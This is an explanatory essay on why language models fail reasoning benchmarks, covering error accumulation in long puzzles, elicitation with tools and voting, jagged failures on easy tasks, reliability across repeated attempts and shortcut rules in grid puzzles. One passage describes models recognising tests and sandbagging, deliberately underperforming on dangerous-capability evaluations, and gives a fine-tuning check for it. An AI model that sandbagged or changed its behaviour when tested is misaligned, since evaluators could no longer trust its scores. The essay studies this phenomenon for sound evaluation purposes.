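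A constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks. If that means 95%, the same accuracy per move would give it a 66% chance of solving eight disks, but it scored close to zero. Models also sometimes made their first error earlier with twelve disks than with ten, which a constant rate wouldn't predict. Something about the larger puzzles made each move less reliable.

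Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose an explanation that doesn't involve reasoning. Each step of a repetitive task should depend on only a few earlier tokens, such as two digits and a carry when adding. They suggest that the model's attention also picks up a little from irrelevant tokens. These small errors add up as the task gets longer, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. They assume that the total follows a bell curve whose width is proportional to the length of the task, c. If there are two independent directions in which the model can go wrong, the chance of a fully correct answer is

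1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r is a measure of the noise. Suppose a model has 99% accuracy at some length. At twice the length this formula gives 68%, at four times 25%, and at eight times 7%. With constant, independent errors the figures would be 98%, 96% and 92%. So a steep collapse can follow from small errors that no one would notice on a short task.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the general form of this formula on eight tasks, with about 200,000 prompts. For Tower of Hanoi, they always used ten disks and varied only how many of the first moves the model had to list. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution would not help, and gave the model a rule for working out each move from its number. Accuracy still collapsed as the list grew, and the formula fitted the results well.

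The formula's good fit is only weak evidence for the mechanism, because a curve with two adjustable parameters can match many smooth declines. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked again when the prompt prescribed a method, which suggests the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. But the Hanoi experiment shows that accuracy can collapse even when the puzzle stays the same and the model has nothing to plan.

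### Telling slips from a failure to reason

A model that loses track of its plan on large puzzles would also produce a steep drop in the curve, so researchers can't tell from the curve's shape whether the model lacks the ability. They can learn more by giving the model the plan and testing the steps separately.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required almost nothing but execution. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At each turn it got a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was fully correct less than half the time when it had to answer directly.

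To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. When every total in the record was correct, large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted, the worse the models did, even though each turn was scored only on whether the model updated the total correctly. The models seemed to be continuing the pattern of mistakes in the record. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning did not have this problem, so it is unlikely to fully explain the failures of the reasoning models Apple tested.

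In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) returned to two of the original puzzles. They gave models the best strategy for each and asked for every move separately, 25 or 50 times, starting from a correct position. This let them measure directly how often a model fails at each step.

When OpenAI's o4-mini attempted Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its errors were rare and spread evenly, with an error rate of no more than 8% on any step. Voting among repeated answers easily removes errors of this kind. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used voting in a system that handled one move at a time, and the system completed more than a million Tower of Hanoi moves without a mistake.

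In Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Voting can't correct those steps because the same wrong answer keeps getting the most votes. In these cases, o4-mini usually chose the right move but left one checker out of a long row of identical ones when it wrote down the new board. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra one. The difficult steps also differed from model to model, so the puzzle alone doesn't explain the errors.

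The models that fail here lack the ability to copy long rows of identical symbols reliably. But this ability is much narrower than reasoning, and nobody could have identified it from the score. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, which would test their explanation directly.

Newer models can solve much larger puzzles with help. The models Apple tested were already collapsing in Checker Jumping at four checkers a side, which takes 24 moves. Pushkin and Abbé had GPT-5.2 predict each move several times and, if the predictions disagreed, look eight moves ahead and vote. It then solved every puzzle with up to 16 checkers a side, or 288 moves, and 80% of those with 17. But *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still found collapse when it tested reasoning models on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi. It attributes the collapse to local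 errors that compound once the model can no longer keep track of the state of the puzzle.

### Prompts, tools, time and attempts

GPT-5.2 got through 288 moves with the help of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, time and repeated attempts to bring out a model's best performance. Scores can depend heavily on elicitation. For example, o4-mini solved 14% of puzzles with 11 checkers a side when it gave one answer per move, 76% with voting, and 100% with voting and looking ahead.

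A model that fails a task may do better with a different prompt. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply long numbers by first rewriting them as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place. It then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Giving a model time to reason can also help. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 could not add up even four numbers from the dictionary in a single turn when it had to answer at once, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, could add up more than 100.

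If a model has a 20% chance of solving an item on each independent attempt, it has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8^10). Whether this should count as a pass depends on how people will use the model. If a program can check the answers, as with a mathematical proof in a formal language, one success in ten attempts may be enough. If nobody can tell which answer is correct, the 20% success rate on a single attempt is more informative.

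This calculation applies to a single item, not to an average score. A model that scores 20% on a benchmark may have a 20% chance on every item, or it may always solve the same fifth of the items and never solve the rest. Ten attempts would raise its score to 89% in the first case and leave it at 20% in the second. Apple's team looked at repeated attempts and found that the models failed the largest puzzles no matter how many attempts they made within the available computing budget. This is better evidence of a real limit than a low average from single attempts.

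Tools can make the largest difference. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested two 2026 models, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, on a logic task in which the model must work out a hidden formula one term at a time. At each step, the model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and must cancel the effect of the earlier terms to find the next one. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

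| Earlier terms | Sol 5.6, no tools | Sol 5.6, running code | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

The last row excludes four requests to Sol that failed because of server errors. Counting them as wrong would lower Sol's result with code to 88%.

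A benchmark builder who looked only at the last row of results without tools would conclude that neither model could do the task, but with code both almost always succeeded. To test whether writing a program was enough by itself, Koplow and colleagues gave two smaller Qwen models the full record of a step the models had solved with code, including the program, but turned off code execution. The models couldn't carry out the working procedure in text and did no better than chance on the next step, even after three opportunities to revise.

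Shojaee and colleagues ruled out tools on principle. They compare a model that runs code to a student who wants to use software in a test of integration by hand, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. The rule is reasonable for studying what a network can do unaided, but poor for predicting how a model will perform at work, where it can usually run code. A score obtained without tools shouldn't be used to predict performance with them, nor a score obtained with tools to judge unaided ability.

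### When a model does less than it can

A model may also fail because it tends to behave in a way that the item penalizes. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such tendencies propensities. Examples are a liking for risk and a readiness to answer when unsure. More ability always helps, but both too much and too little of a propensity can cause a failure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two item response curves, so that the chance of success is high only when the model's propensity θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

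A × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))

Here a sets how sharply the chance falls at the limits, and A scales the peak to 1. In one of the paper's examples, a model with a bias towards red has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias causes a wrong answer. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias causes one. The model can compare 100 with 101 in either case.

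The team pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other and gave them easy questions, so that wrong answers would rarely come from a lack of ability. Propensities measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining propensities with abilities gave better predictions than using either alone. Because the researchers induced these propensities, the results show that propensities can change scores, but not how many failures they cause on ordinary benchmarks.

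The shorter chains of thought in Apple's experiments may reflect low effort. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw the same decline in Gemini's output per request, even though they requested only a few moves at a time. They interpret the decline as the model implicitly recognizing that it can't solve the puzzle. The decline could also be a habit from training, where long attempts at hopeless problems may rarely have earned a reward. We can't tell from token counts alone which explanation is right, or whether more effort would have helped.

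A model may also recognize a test and change its behaviour. Test prompts often have recognizable features, such as invented company names or a strict answer format. A model that notices them might be more careful than usual in a safety test. In a test of dangerous abilities, it might do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would then look the same as that of a model that lacks the ability. The chain of thought may mention that the situation looks like a test. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't notice, because a model need not write down everything that affects its answer.

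One way to check is to train the model briefly on similar items and see whether its score jumps. If it does, and the training was too slight to teach the skill, the model must have been able to produce the answers already. Training Qwen with random rewards accidentally brought out existing ability in this way, raising its MATH-500 score even though the rewards contained no information about mathematics.

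### What a claim of inability needs

A claim that a model can't do something should specify the conditions. For example, Apple's results support the claim that a model cannot write out 255 correct moves without tools, but not the claim that it cannot solve Tower of Hanoi. Testers should also confirm before running the test that every item has a solution.

Showing that a model lacks an ability also requires enough attempts. A model with an 11% chance of solving an item on each attempt would fail 25 times in a row about 5% of the time, and a model with a 3% chance would do so 47% of the time. Given 100 attempts, the second model would have a 95% chance of solving the item at least once. So 25 failures in a row are good evidence that a model is unreliable, but not that it can never succeed.

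The tester should also have tried hard to help the model, with better prompts, more time to reason and, if the claim allows them, tools. If the model still fails, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability than a failure on a single default prompt. It doesn't prove that no prompt would work, and a later success under fair conditions would refute the claim.

To claim that a model lacks a general ability such as reasoning, researchers need evidence that this ability is what failed. For long answers, they need to check whether the model can do each step in isolation and whether it still fails when given the plan. Apple's experiments with large Tower of Hanoi puzzles don't meet this standard, because errors in carrying out a known procedure could explain why accuracy collapsed.

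The 11-move River Crossing puzzle comes closer to showing a missing ability, because it is short and solvable and several models still failed it. The Apple team also published part of Claude's reasoning on an even smaller version, in which Claude reported a problem with the safety rule when there was none. This suggests that Claude had trouble applying the rule. Testing each crossing separately, as Pushkin and Abbé did with the checkers, would show whether Claude misapplied the rule in the same positions every time.

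## Why do models fail easy tasks after passing hard ones?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write out all 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, yet it seems to have misapplied a rule in a tiny River Crossing puzzle. Researchers use the term "jagged intelligence" for this pattern, in which a model succeeds at work that few people could do but fails at something most people find simple.

The contrast has grown sharper as models have improved. AI has helped make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for how fluids move. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper from Google DeepMind, contrasts this with two questions about pictures that models from several companies get wrong. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them, and the other asks for the colour of the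 third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Other well-known failures have disappeared. Models of the GPT-4 generation struggled to form an acronym from the second letter of each word in a list. McCoy, Yao and colleagues found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did this correctly 99.9% of the time. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in an annual contest on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that are new to the solver, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Those entries were systems built for the contest, so an ordinary chatbot may not do as well.

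### Easy for whom?

The tasks we call easy are easy for people, and there is no particular reason they should also be easy for a model. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares this mismatch to human back pain. Our spines evolved for life on four legs, and walking upright strains them. Similarly, a system trained to predict the next word of internet text may have odd weaknesses when people use it for arithmetic.

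How hard a task is for people does partly predict how hard it is for models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 42 open-weight models on everyday reasoning questions. People's accuracy was about five percentage points higher on questions where a model's preference for the right answer was one standard deviation stronger. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), models wrote more reasoning before answering questions that people disagreed about, with a correlation of up to 0.50. The correlation between how much the models wrote and how long people took to answer was never above 0.25.

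People also make mistakes on "easy" questions. Humanity's First Exam includes a seed question only if at least three of four human raters got it right, yet those raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of the benchmark's prompts right on a single attempt, so it is probably more accurate than the raters, even though the questions were selected because models fail them. Kelly and colleagues included only seed questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Selecting questions this way works well for finding weaknesses, but it can't measure how often they appear in ordinary use.

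There are four common explanations for failures on easy tasks: the task or its answer may be rare in training text, the text may be split into tokens that make the task harder, the question may contain a distracting detail, or the model may answer partly at random. Researchers have tested the explanations about rarity and distracting details by changing the question or the instructions to see whether the result changes. The token explanation is mostly proposed after a failure, though it is plausible for some spelling mistakes. Repeating a question directly measures randomness, but it doesn't explain why the model doesn't reliably give the right answer.

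### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

The best-known test of the first explanation uses a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Someone who can decode a shift of 13 can also decode a shift of 12. But the shift of 13 is a popular way to hide spoilers online, and McCoy and colleagues estimate that it is over 100 times more common in internet text. They predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text.

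Both predictions held for GPT-4. It decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Its wrong answers could still be fluent sentences. When a message encoded with a shift of 12 should have been decoded as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

The effect also appeared in tasks other than ciphers. GPT-4 correctly reversed a list of words 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not. It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

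This is better evidence than most explanations of model errors have, because the team derived the predictions from how models are trained and then tested them. Comparing likely and unlikely answers also keeps the task the same. It is an imperfect intervention, though, because two sentences can differ in more than their probability, and the team could not change GPT-4's training data.

Reasoning models have reduced the effect but not removed it. In the 2024 follow-up, o1-preview's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared, partly because the tests had become too easy to show it. But when McCoy and colleagues made every word in a sorting task begin with "i", the model did better at alphabetical order than at the reverse. It also did better on the shift of 13 than on the shift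 of 12 when the messages were less likely.

o1-preview also used far more hidden reasoning tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, even though its accuracy was almost identical on both tasks. Two tasks with scores near 100% can therefore differ in how hard they are for the model, and a small increase in difficulty may bring back the gap in accuracy.

Some chains of thought show how a preference for likely text could cause errors. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gave shift ciphers to DeepSeek-R1 and to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Both often treated their decoded text as a possible mistake because it made no sense in English. This check is sensible when the message is a sentence but misleading when the correct answer is a random string. Neither QwQ-32B nor an ordinary model of the same size decoded more than 8% of random strings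 at any of three shifts.

### A puzzle with known training data

Outsiders can only estimate how common a task is in a commercial model's training text. Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* by training a small language model from scratch on the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

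A conventional program wrote a million training examples by solving random boards. Each example began with 16 tokens describing the starting board, followed by tokens naming the tile to move at each step and a final token marking the puzzle as solved. Bhatia tested the model on 3,000 random boards. The model matched the program's solution move for move on 2,996 and solved two more by another route.

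Then Bhatia gave the model a board that was one move from solved. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to move a stuck tile. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. Random variation can't explain these failures, because Bhatia always took the most probable move, and the model gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Random boards are almost never easy. Of the puzzle's roughly 10.5 trillion possible arrangements, only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. The model was nearly perfect on the well-scrambled boards that made up its training data, but its accuracy fell sharply on easier ones.

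The training data contained a million examples of the last move, because every solution passes through a board that is one move from the end. In those examples, the nearly solved board was the result of a long series of moves and was almost never the board described in the opening 16 tokens. The model had learned to finish the puzzle after a long series of moves but couldn't do it when the puzzle started one move from the end, though the two situations look the same to a person.

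This is the clearest demonstration that a task can be easy for people and hard for a model because of what the training data left out. Because a program generates the data, anyone can test the explanation by adding easy boards and training the model again. The lesson is harder to apply to large models. They may fail some everyday questions because people rarely write down the obvious, but this is a guess about what the training text contains.

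### Letters inside tokens

In 2024, many models gave the wrong answer when people asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that a model receives the word as a few chunks, called tokens, rather than as ten letters, so it must have learned which letters each token contains. This reasonably explains mistakes in spelling and letter counting, and McCoy and colleagues list tokens among the influences on accuracy.

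Reading text in tokens doesn't make the task impossible, though, because o1-preview also reads tokens and could still pick out second letters. It may have spelled out each word first, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI hides the model's chain of thought.

Tokens don't fully explain other errors. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one example but also answered 30 when there were 29. McCoy and colleagues point out that 30 is the more common number in text, which would explain why the model erred toward it. Tokens also can't fully explain the error with 9.8 and 9.11, because Sandoval corrected it by changing only the format of the question.

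It is easy to test directly whether tokens are the problem. If they are, putting spaces between the letters of "strawberry" should help, and spacing out letters should help less on questions that don't depend on spelling.

### The car-wash question

When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed, Gemini and DeepSeek models recommended walking because the distance is so short. The correct answer is to drive, because the car needs to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) calls this salience bias, in which a prominent detail, here the distance, leads the model to calculate or compare before checking whether its plan could work.

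Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 items, but these differ from the original question in an important way. The car-wash question has a good answer. Every SaliTrap item asks for help with something impossible, surrounded by numbers that invite a calculation. The items fall into four groups:

- A tool lacks a property it needs, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water.
- The setting prevents the tool from working, such as a lighter 50 metres under water.
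- The plan breaks the order of time or the limits of the body, such as buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain.
- A rule excludes the substitute, such as a photograph of banknotes offered as payment.

Experts wrote the first scenarios, and a program expanded them. Three models then checked that each task was still impossible, that its wording sounded natural, and that a model couldn't avoid the problem by answering only a harmless part of the request. A strong reasoning model attempted each task. If it spotted the trap, another model rewrote the task to hide the trap better. The team kept the tasks that caused a failure, which partly explains the low scores. They kept up to five versions of each scenario, so the 1,145 tasks come from at least 229 scenarios.

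A judge model put each response into one of five categories. A response passed only if it identified the impossibility and refused with a sound explanation. The other four categories were for responses that did the task without raising the problem, noticed the problem only after working with the numbers, noticed it but complied anyway, or refused without showing any understanding. This standard is strict, since a response that warned the user and then did the requested sum would fail, even though some users might want that.

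The team tested 12 models. The table gives the share of items that five of them passed.

| Model | Unsuitable tool | Wrong setting | Time or body | Rule | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 45.7% | 62.5% | 63.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 39.0% | 42.9% | 46.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.1% | 25.6% | 30.2% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.5% | 19.5% | 27.6% | 24.7% | 23.8% |
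| MiniMax-M2.7 | 6.2% | 6.7% | 8.0% | 11.1% | 8.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score of the 12 models, and eight models passed fewer than 30% of the items. The breakdown by type of failure needs more caution, because the paper evidently counts some responses twice. DeepSeek-R1's passes, failures to raise the problem and cases where it knowingly complied add up to 99.6% of its responses, but the paper's other figures imply that the model noticed the problem late in another 17%.

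To compare the models' failures, the team took each pair of models and divided the number of items both failed by the number at least one failed. The failures of the weaker open-weight models overlapped most, and Claude Opus 4.7's failures were the least similar to every other model's. The team concluded that weak models converge on the same failures and that different training produces different blind spots.

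The overlap figures are weak support for this, because overlap rises with the failure rate. Two models that each failed a random 90% of items would have an overlap of 82%, compared with 33% if each failed a random half. We should therefore expect weak models to look alike and the strongest to look unusual, even if their failures had no common cause. The table has better evidence of different blind spots, since items with unsuitable tools were the hardest group for Claude Opus 4.7 and the easiest for GPT-5.5.

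Wu, Xue and colleagues argue that models have the relevant common sense but don't apply it. They retested four of the models on cases where each had noticed the problem but complied anyway. Every model passed over 90% of these cases when told about the trap or asked about the underlying fact on its own. That isn't surprising, since the models had already noticed the problem. The experiment left out the cases where a model never noticed, which were more common for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

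The team's other intervention is more convincing. They gave two models the whole benchmark again with an added instruction, and all three instructions they tried raised the scores. Telling the model to check first whether the task was feasible helped most. Forcing it to write a verdict on feasibility before continuing helped least, perhaps because the model wrote the verdict without really checking. Many of these failures therefore depend on how the model approaches the question. But every item in the benchmark is impossible, so an instruction that made a model more likely to call any task impossible would also raise its score. A fair test would include similar tasks that are possible.

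The evidence that numbers in particular cause the failures is weaker. In all four groups, models did worse on items with more numbers, but those items may also have been longer or harder in other ways. If the explanation is right, removing the distance from the car-wash question should make models more likely to recommend driving.

### Getting it right every time

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. If it has a 99% chance of being right on each independent attempt, its chance of being right 100 times in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The same arithmetic applies to errors that accumulate within one long answer. A user who asks once will probably get a correct answer, but a company that runs the same check thousands of times a day will see errors regularly.

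Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, measures this kind of reliability. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has one seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same. Under the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it gives 16 correct answers, one for each of the four prompts on each of four attempts. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models without tools and report these results for the best five.

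| Measure | What the model must do | Result for the top five |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Answer correctly on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Family pass@4 | Succeed at least once in repeated attempts | 100% |
| Family pass^4 | Give all 16 correct answers | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The 92.4% is GPT-6.2 Astra's result. The 100% in the middle row means the leading models can do every kind of task in the benchmark, so their failures come from inconsistency. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

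These lapses must be concentrated in a small number of families, because chance alone would spread them more widely. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of success on every attempt at every prompt, it would complete only about 70% of families without an error (0.978^16), but it completed 92.4%. Something about the questions it sometimes fails leaves the model uncertain, and the random choice of tokens then decides whether a particular attempt succeeds. Always taking the most probable token would make the answers more consistent, but they could still be consistently wrong, as the 15-puzzle model showed.

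Most of the difficult questions involve images. Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include a picture. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the two largest groups of errors were misjudged positions, directions or paths, at 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects, at 23%. More time to reason helped far less with these visual errors than with errors involving text and symbols. That would make sense if the model had misread the picture at the start, because careful reasoning about a wrong description still leads to a wrong answer. Since most of the errors are visual, splitting words into tokens can't be the main cause of the failures in this benchmark.

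In a 2024 Nature study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. Larger models with more training in following instructions got more answers right overall, but they still made mistakes on the easiest questions, so there was no level of difficulty at which users could rely on them to be right. They were also more likely to give a wrong answer where earlier models had avoided the question.

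Today's leading models are much closer to having such a zone. The top five get at least 96% right on a single attempt at Humanity's First Exam, though the comparison isn't direct because the exam relies heavily on images and its builders chose questions that had recently caused failures. Reliability still varies widely among strong models. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models available to the public, completed only 73.7% of the families without an error, according to Faisal, and even GPT-6.2 Astra made at least one mistake in about one family in 13.

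## Do correct answers come from the reasoning the test was meant to measure?

Even a model that answered every item correctly every time might not be using the ability the benchmark was built to measure. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans succeeded only when he could see someone who knew the answer. Without meaning to, questioners leaned forward a little to watch the hoof and straightened up when the count was right, and Hans stopped tapping when they did.

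Hans had found a shortcut, a way to answer a test correctly without using the ability it is meant to measure. Nobody could have discovered this from his score, because a horse that could count would have scored the same. Pfungst discovered it by testing Hans in conditions where counting and watching people gave different results. A good score can also come from memorized answers, and the score alone would not reveal this. Researchers who study language models can change the test conditions too, and they can ask the model to explain its answer.

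### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

ConceptARC is a benchmark of grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 items.

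In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave these items to three reasoning models and asked for the finished grid and the rule in words. The models received the grids as images or as text in which each colour was a digit from 0 to 9. In the main comparison, they could also run Python code. The team compared the models with people who had solved the same puzzles as images in an earlier study.

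Members of the team then read the rules and sorted them into three groups. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle was designed around. An unintended rule fits all the example pairs but relies on something else, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. These judgments are partly subjective, but when four people independently classified the same 192 rules, each pair of people agreed on 84.8% of them on average.

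In one puzzle, each input is a row of coloured cells and the output is the colour in the middle. OpenAI's o3 stated that rule. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort their digits, and pick the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. These invented rows show how the two rules can give the same answer for one row and different answers for another.

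| Row | Colour in the middle | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 3 6 8 8 | 6 | 6, the only colour that occurs once |
| 2 5 7 | 5 | 5, the second smallest of three |
| 5 2 7 | 2 | 5, the second smallest of three |

On the real puzzle, Claude's rule fitted the examples and gave the correct answer for the test row, so Claude would pass under ordinary scoring. But the digits are arbitrary labels for colours, and assigning different digits could change Claude's answer without changing the puzzle.

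The next table gives the main results, from the runs in which models could use code.

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Wrong grids with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 27.2% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 18.6% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 27.6% | 5.8% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 30.0% | 27.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 39.4% | 11.2% |
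| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 21.5% | 20.1% |
| People, images | 73% | 7.3% | Not collected |

Accuracy overestimated the models' abstract reasoning with text and underestimated it with images. With text, o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but it gave an unintended or incorrect rule for its correct grids much more often than people did. With images, Gemini gave the intended rule for 23.5% of the items but got only 5.8% of the grids right, often because it got the size of a grid or the position of an object wrong.

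The percentages also show where o3's lead over Claude came from. With text, o3 got 363 grids right and Claude 264, yet each stated the intended rule for about 275 items. About half of the 99-grid gap arose because o3 carried out the intended rule more accurately. The other half came from unintended rules that happened to work, which gave o3 76 correct grids and Claude 25. (Claude also lost about 20 grids because it wrote them in a format the grader didn't accept.)

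o3's grid was right 96% of the time when its stated rule was the intended one, but only 55% of the time when the rule was unintended. The gap matters even to someone who doesn't care whether a model reasons as people do, because a shortcut that fits the examples may fail on the next case.

The human figure is less certain than it looks, because for about 19% of people's correct grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those out raises the human figure to about 9%. If all of them were shortcuts, which is unlikely, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw the grids as pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would use numerical patterns if they saw digits instead.

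A small additional test supports the idea that models exploit the digits. Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark of the same kind, with each digit replaced by a symbol such as "!" or "&". Its accuracy was 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. The puzzles were otherwise identical, so the score depends on the notation. But the model may have had less practice with symbols, which would lower its score even if it used no numerical shortcuts.

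A model's stated rule can also change between runs of the same item. When the team ran 48 items three times, each model's rule fell into the same category in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of items. The rules matched their accompanying grids in over 90% of cases, which makes them a reasonable guide to what the model did. But a model could also reach a grid in some other way and then write a rule that fits it.

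### Ten tests of the same rule

A shortcut that works on one test grid will often fail on another, so a puzzle with more test grids is harder to pass by luck. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates puzzles on the same 16 concepts. They used it to make 1,600 new puzzles, each with three example pairs and ten test grids, and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

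Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight open-weight reasoning models tested, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.17%.

If the model had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have completed about 1% of the puzzles. If it had either grasped each puzzle's rule perfectly or missed it entirely, it would have completed 63%. The actual result lies between these extremes, so in many puzzles the model used a method that worked on some grids and failed on others. This could be a shortcut, part of the intended rule, or the whole rule applied with mistakes. The team didn't ask the model to put its rules into words, so we can't tell which.

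A much smaller model, trained on the puzzles from scratch, did show some evidence of partial rules. It completed 2% of the puzzles with three example pairs per puzzle and 58.3% with 24. Extra examples eliminate more of the wrong rules, though they also give the model more practice.

Stronger models have a similar weakness. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether models could use the rule behind each of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in five ways, such as writing it as a program, judging whether new pairs of grids follow it, and repairing a pair that breaks it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well on the ordinary test grids, but Gemini succeeded in all five ways on 58% of the puzzles and Claude on 38%.

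Much of the drop comes from having five chances to fail. The team checked this on 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tasks. Trying the five different tasks again produced at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and repeating a single task five times did so in 20.2%. Repetition alone would therefore explain most of these failures. Only the difference of about five points is evidence that a model can use a rule in one way but not in another.

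### A level won under a false theory

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Each game's replay records every action and any reasoning the model writes. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) reports what ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, found in 160 replays. The foundation's staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

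Both models scored below 1%. Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how the action could help it win. The models also misidentified new games as familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout.

Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game, ka59, in 37 actions. It reasoned that clicking teleported the character it was controlling. This was wrong, but the level could be completed despite the mistake. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects. Opus built on its false theory, clicked on each target to "fill" it, and never recovered. Someone who saw only the first level's result would have thought that Opus understood the game.

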